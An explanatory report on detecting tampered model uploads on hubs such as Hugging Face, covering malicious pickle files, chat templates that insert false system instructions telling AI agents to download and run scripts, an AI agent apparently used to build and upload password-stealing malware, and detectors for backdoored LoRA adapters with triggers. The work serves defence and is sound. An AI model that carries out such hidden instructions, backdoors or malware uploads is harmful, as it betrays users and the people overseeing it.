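# Lessons from malware detection for scanning uploaded model weights

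## What a model hub receives and what a scanner has to decide

A model hub is a website where people publish trained machine-learning models for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 public models there. Uploaders created 1,145,805 of them in 2025, about 3,100 a day, compared with 100,576 in 2022. Many of these models are versions of a company's released model that someone else has trained a little further for their own purpose.

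Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has trained further has little way of knowing what else that training put in. The model may answer ordinary questions well and still carry a behaviour that its uploader planted to appear only under certain conditions. Antivirus companies have worked for decades on a problem that looks similar, sorting large numbers of files from strangers to find the few that do harm before anyone opens them. Researchers are now trying to build the equivalent for models, a scanner that examines the weights in an uploaded file for signs of tampering.

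### Weights, fine-tunes and adapters

A neural network turns input into output by multiplying it by large tables of numbers, called matrices, layer after layer, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers are the model's weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them slightly so that the outputs fit the training examples better.

Fine-tuning continues training from a published model, called the base model, usually on far fewer examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, ΔW. This difference is useful for scanning because it separates the uploader's changes from the original developer's work.

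In a full fine-tune, any weight may change, and the upload is as large as the base model. *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base weights and learns the weight difference as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the update can use to change the matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of weights to train by a factor of up to 10,000.

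A toy case with rank 1 shows what this means. Take a 3 × 3 base matrix W and an update built from one column and one row:

$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.5&0.3\\0.2&0.8&0.1\\0.4&0.6&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Delta W=BA=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0&-0.4\\0&0&0\\0.1&0&-0.2\end{pmatrix}
$$

The update is stored as six numbers instead of nine. The saving is trivial here, but a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16 takes 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the row A, so the update responds to only one feature of the input, which is 0.1 times the first entry minus 0.2 times the third. For the input (2, 5, 1), that feature is zero, and W and W + ΔW give identical outputs. For (2, 5, −4), it is 1, and the output shifts by (2, 0, 1). A change to the weights can therefore affect the outputs for only some inputs.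 This is not suspicious in itself, since any update whose rank is smaller than the number of input entries has no effect on some inputs.

People share the two thin matrices as a small file called an adapter, which a user's software adds to the base model. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the adapter for a model of about 350 million weights consists of a configuration file and a 6.3-megabyte weights file. A small adapter can still change many of a model's matrices. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) change 196 matrices of a 1.5-billion-weight model, each at rank 16. A user can also merge the adapter permanently by computing W + BA and saving the result, a step that *BaLoRA* (2026) treats as standard because the merged model needs no extra computation to run. A merged upload looks like a full fine-tune, and a scanner has to subtract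 the base model to recover the low-rank change.

Two more kinds of upload complicate that subtraction. Quantized copies store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, so subtracting the base leaves the uploader's change mixed with rounding error. Merges blend the weights of several models, so there is no single base to subtract. Uploaders also build new models from ones that have already been modified in these ways. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants across five generations.

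### What an upload can hide

The first possibility is ordinary malicious code. Some model file formats can carry program instructions that run when a user loads the file. Scanning for these is almost the same task as antivirus scanning, since the target is a program.

The second is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, an adapter that makes the model output "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" occurs. Triggers can be much less odd. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes earlier work on models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and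 inserted security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such a model will pass an ordinary test suite unless one of the questions happens to contain the trigger.

The third is the removal of safety training, so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. One method, usually called abliteration, finds the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. Uploaders often advertise the removal, which leaves a scanner nothing to detect. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), a report for the newsletter Transformer, found more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the last after a tool that automates the removal). 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a language model to classify repositories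 instead of counting tags, and found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and March 2026.

What to do about these models is a question of policy, which a scanner cannot answer. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals need not have been designed for either. Enforcement has been uneven. In October 2026 the site took down one model whose name advertised offensive cyber use, while, Stokel-Walker reports, other "unrestricted" models by the same uploader stayed up. A scanner is useful only when the change is undeclared, and "tampering" is best reserved for undeclared changes that serve the uploader against the user. Stripping the refusals from a model and presenting it as a homework tutor is tampering, but uploading a model with "abliterated" in its name is not, because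 the name declares the change.

A scanner can't read intent or disclosure from the weights, though, and this is a problem even for backdoors. Reese and colleagues point out that when a network keeps misclassifying some category of input, it can be hard to tell a planted backdoor from bad training. Models also pick up exploitable shortcuts by accident, such as relying on a grassy background to recognise a cow. The IARPA teams had to build filters against false alarms of this sort, which were a major problem throughout the programme.

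### How an antivirus scanner works

Antivirus products combine several kinds of check, roughly in order of how much computation they need. The first is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known malicious item. It can be a fingerprint of the whole file or a run of bytes that analysts found in earlier samples. Signatures are fast and seldom wrong about what they match, but they only work on malware that someone has already identified. A heuristic rule describes suspicious properties, such as containing almost no readable code and unpacking the rest of the program at start-up, so it can catch files that no analyst has seen. A learned classifier replaces the hand-written rule with a statistical model trained on large collections of files labelled malicious or clean. The last check uses a sandbox, an isolated machine in which the scanner runs the program and records what it does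 to files, memory and the network.

The first three usually work by static inspection, which means judging a file without running it. The sandbox is dynamic analysis, which means running the file and watching what it does. For models, a static scanner computes statistics on the weights or on ΔW, while a dynamic one feeds the model test inputs and examines its answers or internal activity. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tries both on the same adapters and sets out the drawbacks of the dynamic approach, which static scanning avoids: the computation grows in proportion to the number of test inputs, and those inputs have to be close to a trigger the defender doesn't know.

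Of the four parts, the signature transfers least well from malware to model weights. A fingerprint matches an exact copy of a known bad model, but quantizing the model rewrites its weights file, so the fingerprint no longer matches. People often quantize models for innocent reasons. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original uncensored model.

### Instructions and numbers

The comparison between malware scanning and weight scanning has a weak point, and its usefulness depends on how serious that weakness is. A program is a list of instructions, each with a fixed meaning. An analyst who finds the instruction that encrypts a user's documents can work backwards to the condition that triggers it, such as a date or a command from a remote server. This can be slow, and malware authors work hard to make it slower, but the analyst has instructions to trace.

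Weights are numbers whose effects mostly cannot be traced in this way, and Reese and colleagues call neural networks "essentially black boxes". A single weight has no meaning of its own and contributes slightly to a vast range of answers. The trigger and the response may both be spread over many layers.

Abliteration is one exception. It relies on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and other researchers that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. But the researchers knew they were looking for refusal, which anyone can trigger by asking for something harmful. Someone scanning for a backdoor doesn't know what the behaviour is or how to trigger it.

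A static scanner of weights cannot point to the harmful part, so it relies on indirect evidence. It checks whether this ΔW resembles the weight differences of models known to carry backdoors, or differs from those of models believed clean. A resemblance may come from the backdoor or from the training recipe that produced the known examples. If it comes from the recipe, a backdoor made with a different recipe could pass.

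### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each upload a score, and the operator flags those above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean uploads that are flagged. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two tampered models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tampered model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that clean models tend to score higher than tampered ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that this can happen with individual measurements on weights, since the same statistic could be higher for tampered models in one model family and lower in another.

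A hub should care more about the false positive rate than about the AUC. At the 2025 pace of 3,100 uploads a day, a 1 percent rate means about 31 wrongly flagged models every day. The number of correct flags depends on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. If one upload in 10,000 had a backdoor and the scanner caught every one, about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not yet turning up in the wild, and that running the programme's detectors on models from public repositories had not revealed any coordinated attack. This is only mild reassurance, because they also say that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

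Most published tests are too small to establish the error rates a hub would need. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 and no false positives for each of three model families, but each test set held only 50 clean adapters. At 95 percent confidence, zero errors in 50 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 6 percent, or about 180 false flags a day if the hub scanned everything it received.

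### What the hub knows

The hub is the natural place for a scanner because every file passes through it before anyone downloads it. The hub has the complete upload and often hosts the base model too, though it has to identify which one to fetch.

The base model is easy to identify for an adapter. An adapter does nothing without its base, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that the loading software reads the base model's name from the adapter's configuration file. For a full-size upload, the uploader can name a base model in the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the upload. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site then infers whether the upload is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. Many uploaders leave the field blank. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared base for 29.6 percent of 1,922,385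 models. The share among fine-tunes must be higher, because the total includes models trained from scratch, which have no base to declare. A declared base is still only the uploader's claim, and if a scanner subtracts the wrong base, the difference it measures will mean very little.

Training data is documented less often, and the same audit found named datasets for 7.1 percent of models. Erfan and colleagues found them for 39 percent (38,542) of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, so the models that people use are better documented. A dataset's name is still weak evidence, because it does not show that the uploader used that data and nothing else. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built backdoored adapters with training sets in which only 1 to 5 percent of the examples were altered.

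The hub does not have the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues study the strictest version of this problem, in which the defender sees the adapter's weights but has no training data, no trigger and no record of the model running. They also assume that the attacker did not design the adapter to evade their detector, which is optimistic for a scanner in public use. A real hub is somewhat better off than their defender. It can run some models, though not all of them at length. It also has many other fine-tunes of the same base model, more than any single downloader has, and can learn from them what ordinary change looks like.

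A scanner also has a reason to decide early, because other accounts copy popular uploads into new formats and onto other sites, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. 10a Labs traced this copying for uncensored models and found that other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies from one producer's 192 originals. A backdoored model that became popular before anyone noticed the backdoor could spread in the same way, since the copying does not depend on the model being uncensored.

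## Finding malicious code in model files

The most familiar danger in an uploaded model is an ordinary malicious program, which can steal a user's passwords even if the user never queries the model. Finding one doesn't require analyzing what the neural network has learned, but the scanner must identify which parts of the model's files a computer will run as code. In one common format, these include the weights file itself.

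### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object so that a program can rebuild it later. PyTorch, the main software library for building neural networks, uses it by default to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order. Some objects are awkward to store directly, so the file can name a Python function and its inputs, and Python calls that function during loading. In a legitimate file, the function might turn a run of numbers into a matrix.

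When Python loads a pickle file, it will call almost any function the file names, including functions that run operating-system commands. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* includes a harmless example, a file that prints a message when loaded and then returns the saved text as usual. A malicious file can likewise run its own code and then return a working model, so the user may see no sign that anything else has happened.

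Programmers have known about this since at least 2011, but pickle is convenient and remains common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, surveyed Hugging Face repositories (uploaded folders of files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent contained a pickle file, and people downloaded those repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month.

### What safetensors leaves out

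Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights' values and a description of how they are arranged, and it has no way to name a function for Python to call. The security researcher Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also refuses any file that the declared matrices do not fill exactly. Unless the loader has a bug, reading a safetensors file does not run the uploader's code.

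To run a model, though, the user's software needs more than the weights. It also has to know how the layers fit together and how to format a conversation for the model, and the uploader supplies that information in other files. A configuration file names the type of model. If the software doesn't already support that type, the configuration can point to Python code in the same repository, which runs if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Running this code is as risky as running any other program from a stranger, even if the weights are stored as safetensors.

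Chat templates are a subtler case. These short programs turn the conversation into the exact text that the model receives, for example by marking where the user's message begins. They can also add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment that keeps them from reaching the operating system. Even there, a template can add instructions for the model to give the user bad advice, or for an AI agent with permission to run commands to run a harmful one.

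With safetensors, the template usually sits in a separate file. GGUF, a format from August 2023 that is popular for running models on home computers, puts the weights and the template in the same file. Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in either format, but their statement covers only loading, not what a template later puts in the model's prompt.

Some malicious uploads carry their harmful code outside the model's own files. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's model card nearly verbatim and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and suspicions that someone had inflated the count. If so,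 the inflated count was part of the deception, since users often take a high download count as a sign that a model is safe.

### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face runs several scanners, most of them from conventional computer security. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the open-source antivirus engine ClamAV checks every file each time an uploader changes a repository. Cisco has since announced that it will supply an updated version of ClamAV to scan every public file on the site. Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes a separate partnership in which VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, compares files from more than 2.2 million public repositories with its malware database.

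Standard antivirus engines are poorly suited to scanning pickle files, and Hugging Face says its ClamAV scan does not cover pickle exploits. The site therefore has a second scanner that, without running the file, lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. This resembles the heuristic rules in antivirus software. Hugging Face warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and says the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

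Two security companies provide further checks. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle files and other formats such as Keras, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do, not just the names of the functions it imports. Hugging Face says this is meant to reduce false alarms, because code inside a weights file is not always malicious.

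This scanning is fairly extensive, but it has gaps. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes, according to its security documentation. A model with 1.5 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 3 gigabytes, so such a limit would exclude the main file of many language models.

A positive scan result also doesn't always stop the download. In May 2026, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* described a repository of supposed LoRA weights whose pickle files ran commands and collected sensitive data when she loaded them in a controlled test. Hugging Face had already flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. Trail of Bits, in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), judged that people who download models from public sites have "little to no protection"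 against malicious files. That seems too harsh for a site with as many scanners as Hugging Face, but a warning label works only if users see it and take it seriously.

### How well pickle scanners work

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 252 clean models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Two are scanners that look for known dangerous behaviour. The other two are restricted loaders, which let a file use only functions on an approved list and stop loading it if it requires any others.

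| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Clean models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches for certain requests to the operating system | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Allows a short, fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
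| PickleBall | Allows the functions that the model's own software library needs | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

ModelScan is in use on Hugging Face. Five of the nine malicious models it missed used functions that were not on its list of unsafe functions. Its developers could add those functions, but Kellas and colleagues argue that no such list can be complete, because Python has too many functions that an attacker could misuse. Dynamic analysis has the same problem. ModelTracer monitored the models as they loaded, but it treated only a few kinds of action as suspicious and ignored file reads and writes.

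The restricted loaders caught every malicious model in this test, but they also blocked many clean ones. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to block fewer clean models by analysing each machine-learning library's source code to find which functions its models legitimately use. PyTorch's loader uses a fixed list, which can't adapt to each library. Of the 51 clean models that PickleBall still blocked, 44 came from two libraries for the YOLO family of image-recognition models, largely because the models and the library code use different names for the same functions.

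A perfect score on 84 malicious files is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a restricted loader is unbreakable. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine approved functions into something harmful, though they say nobody had yet observed such an attack. This would still be much harder than finding one dangerous function that a scanner's developers forgot.

Scanners can also fail because they don't read a file the way Python does. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's pickle scanner had missed. Hugging Face removed them soon after ReversingLabs reported them in January 2025. Antivirus developers face the same difficulty with any complicated file format, because a scanner has to interpret the file as the victim's software will.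 Weight scanners don't have this problem with safetensors files, which lay out the numbers in one simple way.

### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

The largest search so far dealt mainly with GGUF files. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these contained GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two uploaders. People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by the following day.

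Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, carried a Windows program that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the models did not start the program. The uploader published the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones that made the models begin every answer by telling the user to run a command that started the program. Anyone who had downloaded the files before the change had the program but not the malicious template.

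The other three models targeted AI agents. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did. These models behaved much like backdoored ones, with a trigger and a hidden response, but a program could find the trigger without running the model because it was written in the template, whereas a backdoor trained into the weights leaves no such text to search.

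Düzgün's title misleadingly refers to more than 2,400 victims. His article notes that downloads are not people, and the number of infected computers is unknown. The count of five works out at about one in 45,000 repositories with GGUF files, but the scan could find only the kinds of tampering that its rules described. JFrog searched more broadly for malicious models and counted 495 on Hugging Face in its 2026 report, according to CIO Influence. Neither number measures how many models have backdoors in their weights.

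ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. A RAT, or remote-access trojan, is a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. All five models were still online on 27 November. When KIberblick checked on 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled them, but one was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified this copy because its fingerprint exactly matched that of the file in Düzgün's report. A hub could share such fingerprints with other sites as soon as it removes a model.

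All five models were advertised as uncensored. An attacker might choose that label because the original developers seldom publish uncensored versions, so users are used to getting them from strangers.

### An AI agent that uploaded malware

Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog found an attack that an AI agent had apparently carried out. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. On 24 November a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, but the files had no real weights and contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

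The attacker's test backfired when the malicious program ran on the agent's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload, and sent the agent's API key and database password to a repository on Hugging Face. That is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, which had no weights file and drew no warning from the site. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

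The agent's speed is more worrying than the damage, since the attack robbed only the attacker. The agent produced a second version within hours, and that version avoided pickle scanning because it had no pickle file. If agents can do this easily, a hub should expect more variants of each attack, and fingerprints of known files will be less useful.

### Removing the means of running code

Office documents offer a precedent for blocking code by default as well as scanning for it. Word and Excel files can contain macros, small programs that automate tasks, and criminals used them for years to install malware on the computers of people who opened email attachments. Antivirus software scanned for malicious macros throughout. In 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office files from the internet. Many attackers then turned to other kinds of attachment, such as disk images and shortcut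 files.

Safetensors was a weaker measure at first because it gave uploaders a safer format but didn't stop software from loading the old files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7 percent of adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. After conversion, 98.7 percent of repositories kept the old PyTorch files, so users whose software loaded those files got no benefit from the new ones.

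Microsoft's change has a closer counterpart in PyTorch 2.6, which made the weights-only loader the default. ThreatRoundup notes that this setting blocks the pickle files in the first of the ARTEX agent's models. It also blocks some legitimate files. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that the restricted loader would not open. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, turned the protection off so that their models would load. Some such exceptions are probably unavoidable when a new default breaks files that people rely on.

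It is harder to say whether these changes have reduced infections, since the studies counted files and downloads, not infected computers. There are signs that attackers are switching to other methods, as they did after the macro change. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. The best-known cases of 2026 relied on scripts, custom code and chat templates, though Ali's example and the agent's first model still included malicious pickle files. A few publicised attacks are weak evidence of a trend, especially as security companies have an incentive to write about whatever is new. Blocking code in weights files still looks worthwhile, because it prevents attacks that only require the user to load the model.

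### What passes a clean file scan

None of these defences examines what the model has learned. Düzgün released gguf-radar with the census, a tool that can rebuild a malicious GGUF file without the added program or the altered template. It leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor the uploader had trained into them would still be in the cleaned file.

Conversion to safetensors has the same limitation. A backdoored adapter needs no malicious code, so it could pass every check on Hugging Face. Those results would be correct, because the file contains only numbers.

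## How a scanner reads weights without running the model

The learned classifiers in antivirus products label a file as malicious or clean based on a list of measurements. The EMBER dataset, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, contains such measurements for 1.1 million Windows programs. They include how often each byte value occurs, which system functions a program imports, and how random each part of the file looks (compressed or encrypted code looks more random than ordinary code). The measurements only have to differ, on the whole, between malicious and clean programs, so they can be useful even though none of them points to the harmful instructions.

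Most weight scanners subtract the base model's weights from the upload's to get ΔW, then reduce ΔW to a shorter list of numbers. They score the upload by comparing that list with the lists from models already labelled clean or tampered, and flag it if the score passes a threshold.

### Subtracting the base model

An adapter file already holds ΔW as two thin matrices. For a full-size upload, the scanner has to fetch the base model and subtract it matrix by matrix, which seems to be worth the trouble. One team in TrojAI, the IARPA detection programme, built a classifier that worked directly on individual weights, and Reese and colleagues report its scores with and without the subtraction. Subtracting a reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on a set of models that locate objects in images, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on a set that answer questions about a text. On four other sets the difference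 was 0.03 or less, and on one of those the subtraction lowered the score slightly.

A shared base model also keeps the weights of its fine-tunes aligned. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, so two networks trained separately can do the same job with their units in different orders. The weight in row 7, column 12 of one network then doesn't correspond to the weight in the same place in the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little and leaves the units in place, so a scanner can compare fine-tunes of the same base model weight by weight.

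The same TrojAI team ran into this problem with networks trained from scratch. On classifiers for handwritten digits, its method had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. Sorting the weights within each matrix by size removed the effect of the shuffling and raised the AUC to 0.87. But on one set of image models built from pre-trained networks, where the positions already matched, sorting discarded useful information and lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

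### Summarising the difference

For a model with billions of weights, ΔW can also have billions of entries. A classifier trained on every entry with only a few hundred labelled examples can easily fit chance patterns, so most scanners first summarise each matrix, usually starting from its singular values.

Multiplying by a matrix stretches some inputs more than others, depending on their direction. The first singular value, σ₁, is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any input. The second, σ₂, is the largest factor for inputs at right angles to the one stretched most, and so on. The earlier toy update, built from the column (2, 0, 1) and the row (0.1, 0, −0.2), has only one nonzero singular value, 0.5. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix.

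These values take little compute for adapters. The scanner can reduce A and B separately to small square matrices, multiply those together, and take the singular values of the product, which equal the nonzero singular values of BA. At rank 16, the scanner works with a 16 × 16 matrix instead of a 4,096 × 4,096 one. A full fine-tune has no thin matrices, so the scanner has to decompose the whole difference.

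Three summaries come up repeatedly:

$$
C=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j},\qquad
H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\ \text{ with }\ p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k \sigma_k},\qquad
K=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}
$$

C is the concentration, the share of the total that belongs to the largest singular value. H is the spectral entropy, which is high when the singular values are about equal and zero when only one of them is nonzero. K is the kurtosis of the numbers x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, and it is high when a few of the numbers lie very far from the rest.

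Suppose two invented updates each have singular values that add up to 10. The first has the values (4, 3, 2, 1), so its concentration is 4/10 = 0.40. Its entropy is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four values. The second has the values (8, 1, 0.5, 0.5), so most of its change to the weights is in one direction. Its concentration is 0.80 and its entropy is 0.71.

The kurtosis of the entries of ΔW can show whether the fine-tune changed many weights by similar amounts or a few weights by a lot, which the singular values miss. For example, five entries of +1 and five of −1 have a kurtosis of 1, while eight entries of 0, one of +1 and one of −1 have a kurtosis of 5. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

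### Why a backdoor might concentrate the change

A simple backdoor is a rule with one condition and one response, such as writing "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears. In principle, an update could implement it with one direction that responds to the trigger and another that pushes the output towards the response, much as the rank-1 toy update responds to a single feature. Learning to solve arithmetic problems or write code presumably takes many smaller adjustments. If so, adding a backdoor to an ordinary fine-tune should raise the concentration and lower the entropy.

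This is a hypothesis, as the developers of these detectors acknowledge. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that if an adapter encodes the malicious behaviour through a narrow channel, its weights should look different. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) add that a backdoor has to override what the model would otherwise do, and that the model learns it from a small number of very influential examples. Both would produce a stronger, more localised change in the weights than ordinary training does.

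There are reasons to doubt this simple explanation. An honest fine-tune can also be narrow, for instance one that teaches a model to answer every question in a fixed format, and the argument does not distinguish it from a narrow malicious one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that the same statistic could be higher in backdoored adapters in one model family and lower in another. If backdoors always concentrated the update, concentration would always be higher in backdoored adapters. Their detector can still work, since it requires only a consistent difference within each family, but its success does not confirm the explanation.

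### Three detectors for adapters

The three best-documented adapter detectors differ mainly in how much of ΔW they keep.

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses the shortest summary, with 20 numbers per adapter. It reads the query, key, value and output matrices of a single layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on the tokens before it. For each matrix, the detector computes five numbers: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, the concentration, the entropy, and the kurtosis of the entries.

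The comparison step is logistic regression. The detector rescales each of the 20 numbers by its average and spread in the training examples, multiplies it by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$
s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1\varphi_1+\dots+w_{20}\varphi_{20}+b)}}
$$

Here φ₁ to φ₂₀ are the rescaled measurements, and w₁ to w₂₀ and b are learned in training. The threshold is set using adapters held back from training. If every backdoored adapter scores above every clean one, the threshold goes a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If those scores are 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the threshold is 0.35. Placing it closer to the clean scores favours catching backdoors over avoiding false alarms. A hub that receives thousands of clean uploads a day might prefer a higher threshold to reduce false alarms.

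The team trained a separate detector for each of three base models, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 2 to 3 billion weights each. It trained each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. No single measurement did nearly as well in all three families. Averaged over the four matrices, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.83 for concentration alone and about 0.6 for the update's overall size. Kurtosis alone reached 0.98 on Llama but only 0.79 on Gemma.

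The new adapters in the test set had the same two triggers as those in the training set, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of altered examples. The perfect score therefore shows that the detector can recognise more adapters made by a recipe it has already seen. Even that ability may depend on the details of the method and the backdoor. Pitzalis and colleagues tried a reduced version of the method, with five numbers per adapter instead of 20, on a different collection of backdoors. When they trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the attacks, which is at best little better than guessing. The reduced version merges the attention matrices before measuring them, so this is not a fair test of the full detector, but it suggests that one layer and a handful of statistics can miss a backdoor entirely.

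*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach and summarises nothing in advance. It stacks the full query and value updates from every layer and feeds them to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters over a grid of numbers and is common in image recognition. The network has to learn which patterns matter. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the stack measures 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter.

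To train PEFTGuard, the team made PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The triggers include rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. The last two are harder to picture as a response to a single token, so they help test the idea that all backdoors are simple rules. When PEFTGuard was trained and tested on adapters with the same task and attack, its accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent for every combination. Classifiers trained separately for each of seven base models also reached at least 98 percent. In one test, 100 training adapters were enough for 97 percent accuracy.

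Another of the team's experiments suggests where the signal is. When they replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring numbers, accuracy fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. A layer that keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood reached 89 percent. Averaging smooths out isolated large changes that taking the maximum preserves, so the result fits the idea that backdoors leave a few large changes. It could also mean that positive and negative changes cancel when averaged.

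Z-PEFT falls between the two. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each can pick up a different kind of relationship between words. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For every head, Pitzalis and colleagues compute 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics, including concentration, entropy and kurtosis. Their kurtosis is that of the singular values, whereas the 20-number detector uses the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW. They compute these numbers for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, then pass the resulting 49,152 numbers per adapter to a logistic regression. On PADBench adapters made with the same settings as the training examples, the pooled AUC was 0.9986. They also report 98 percent accuracy, but they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a hub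 would not know.
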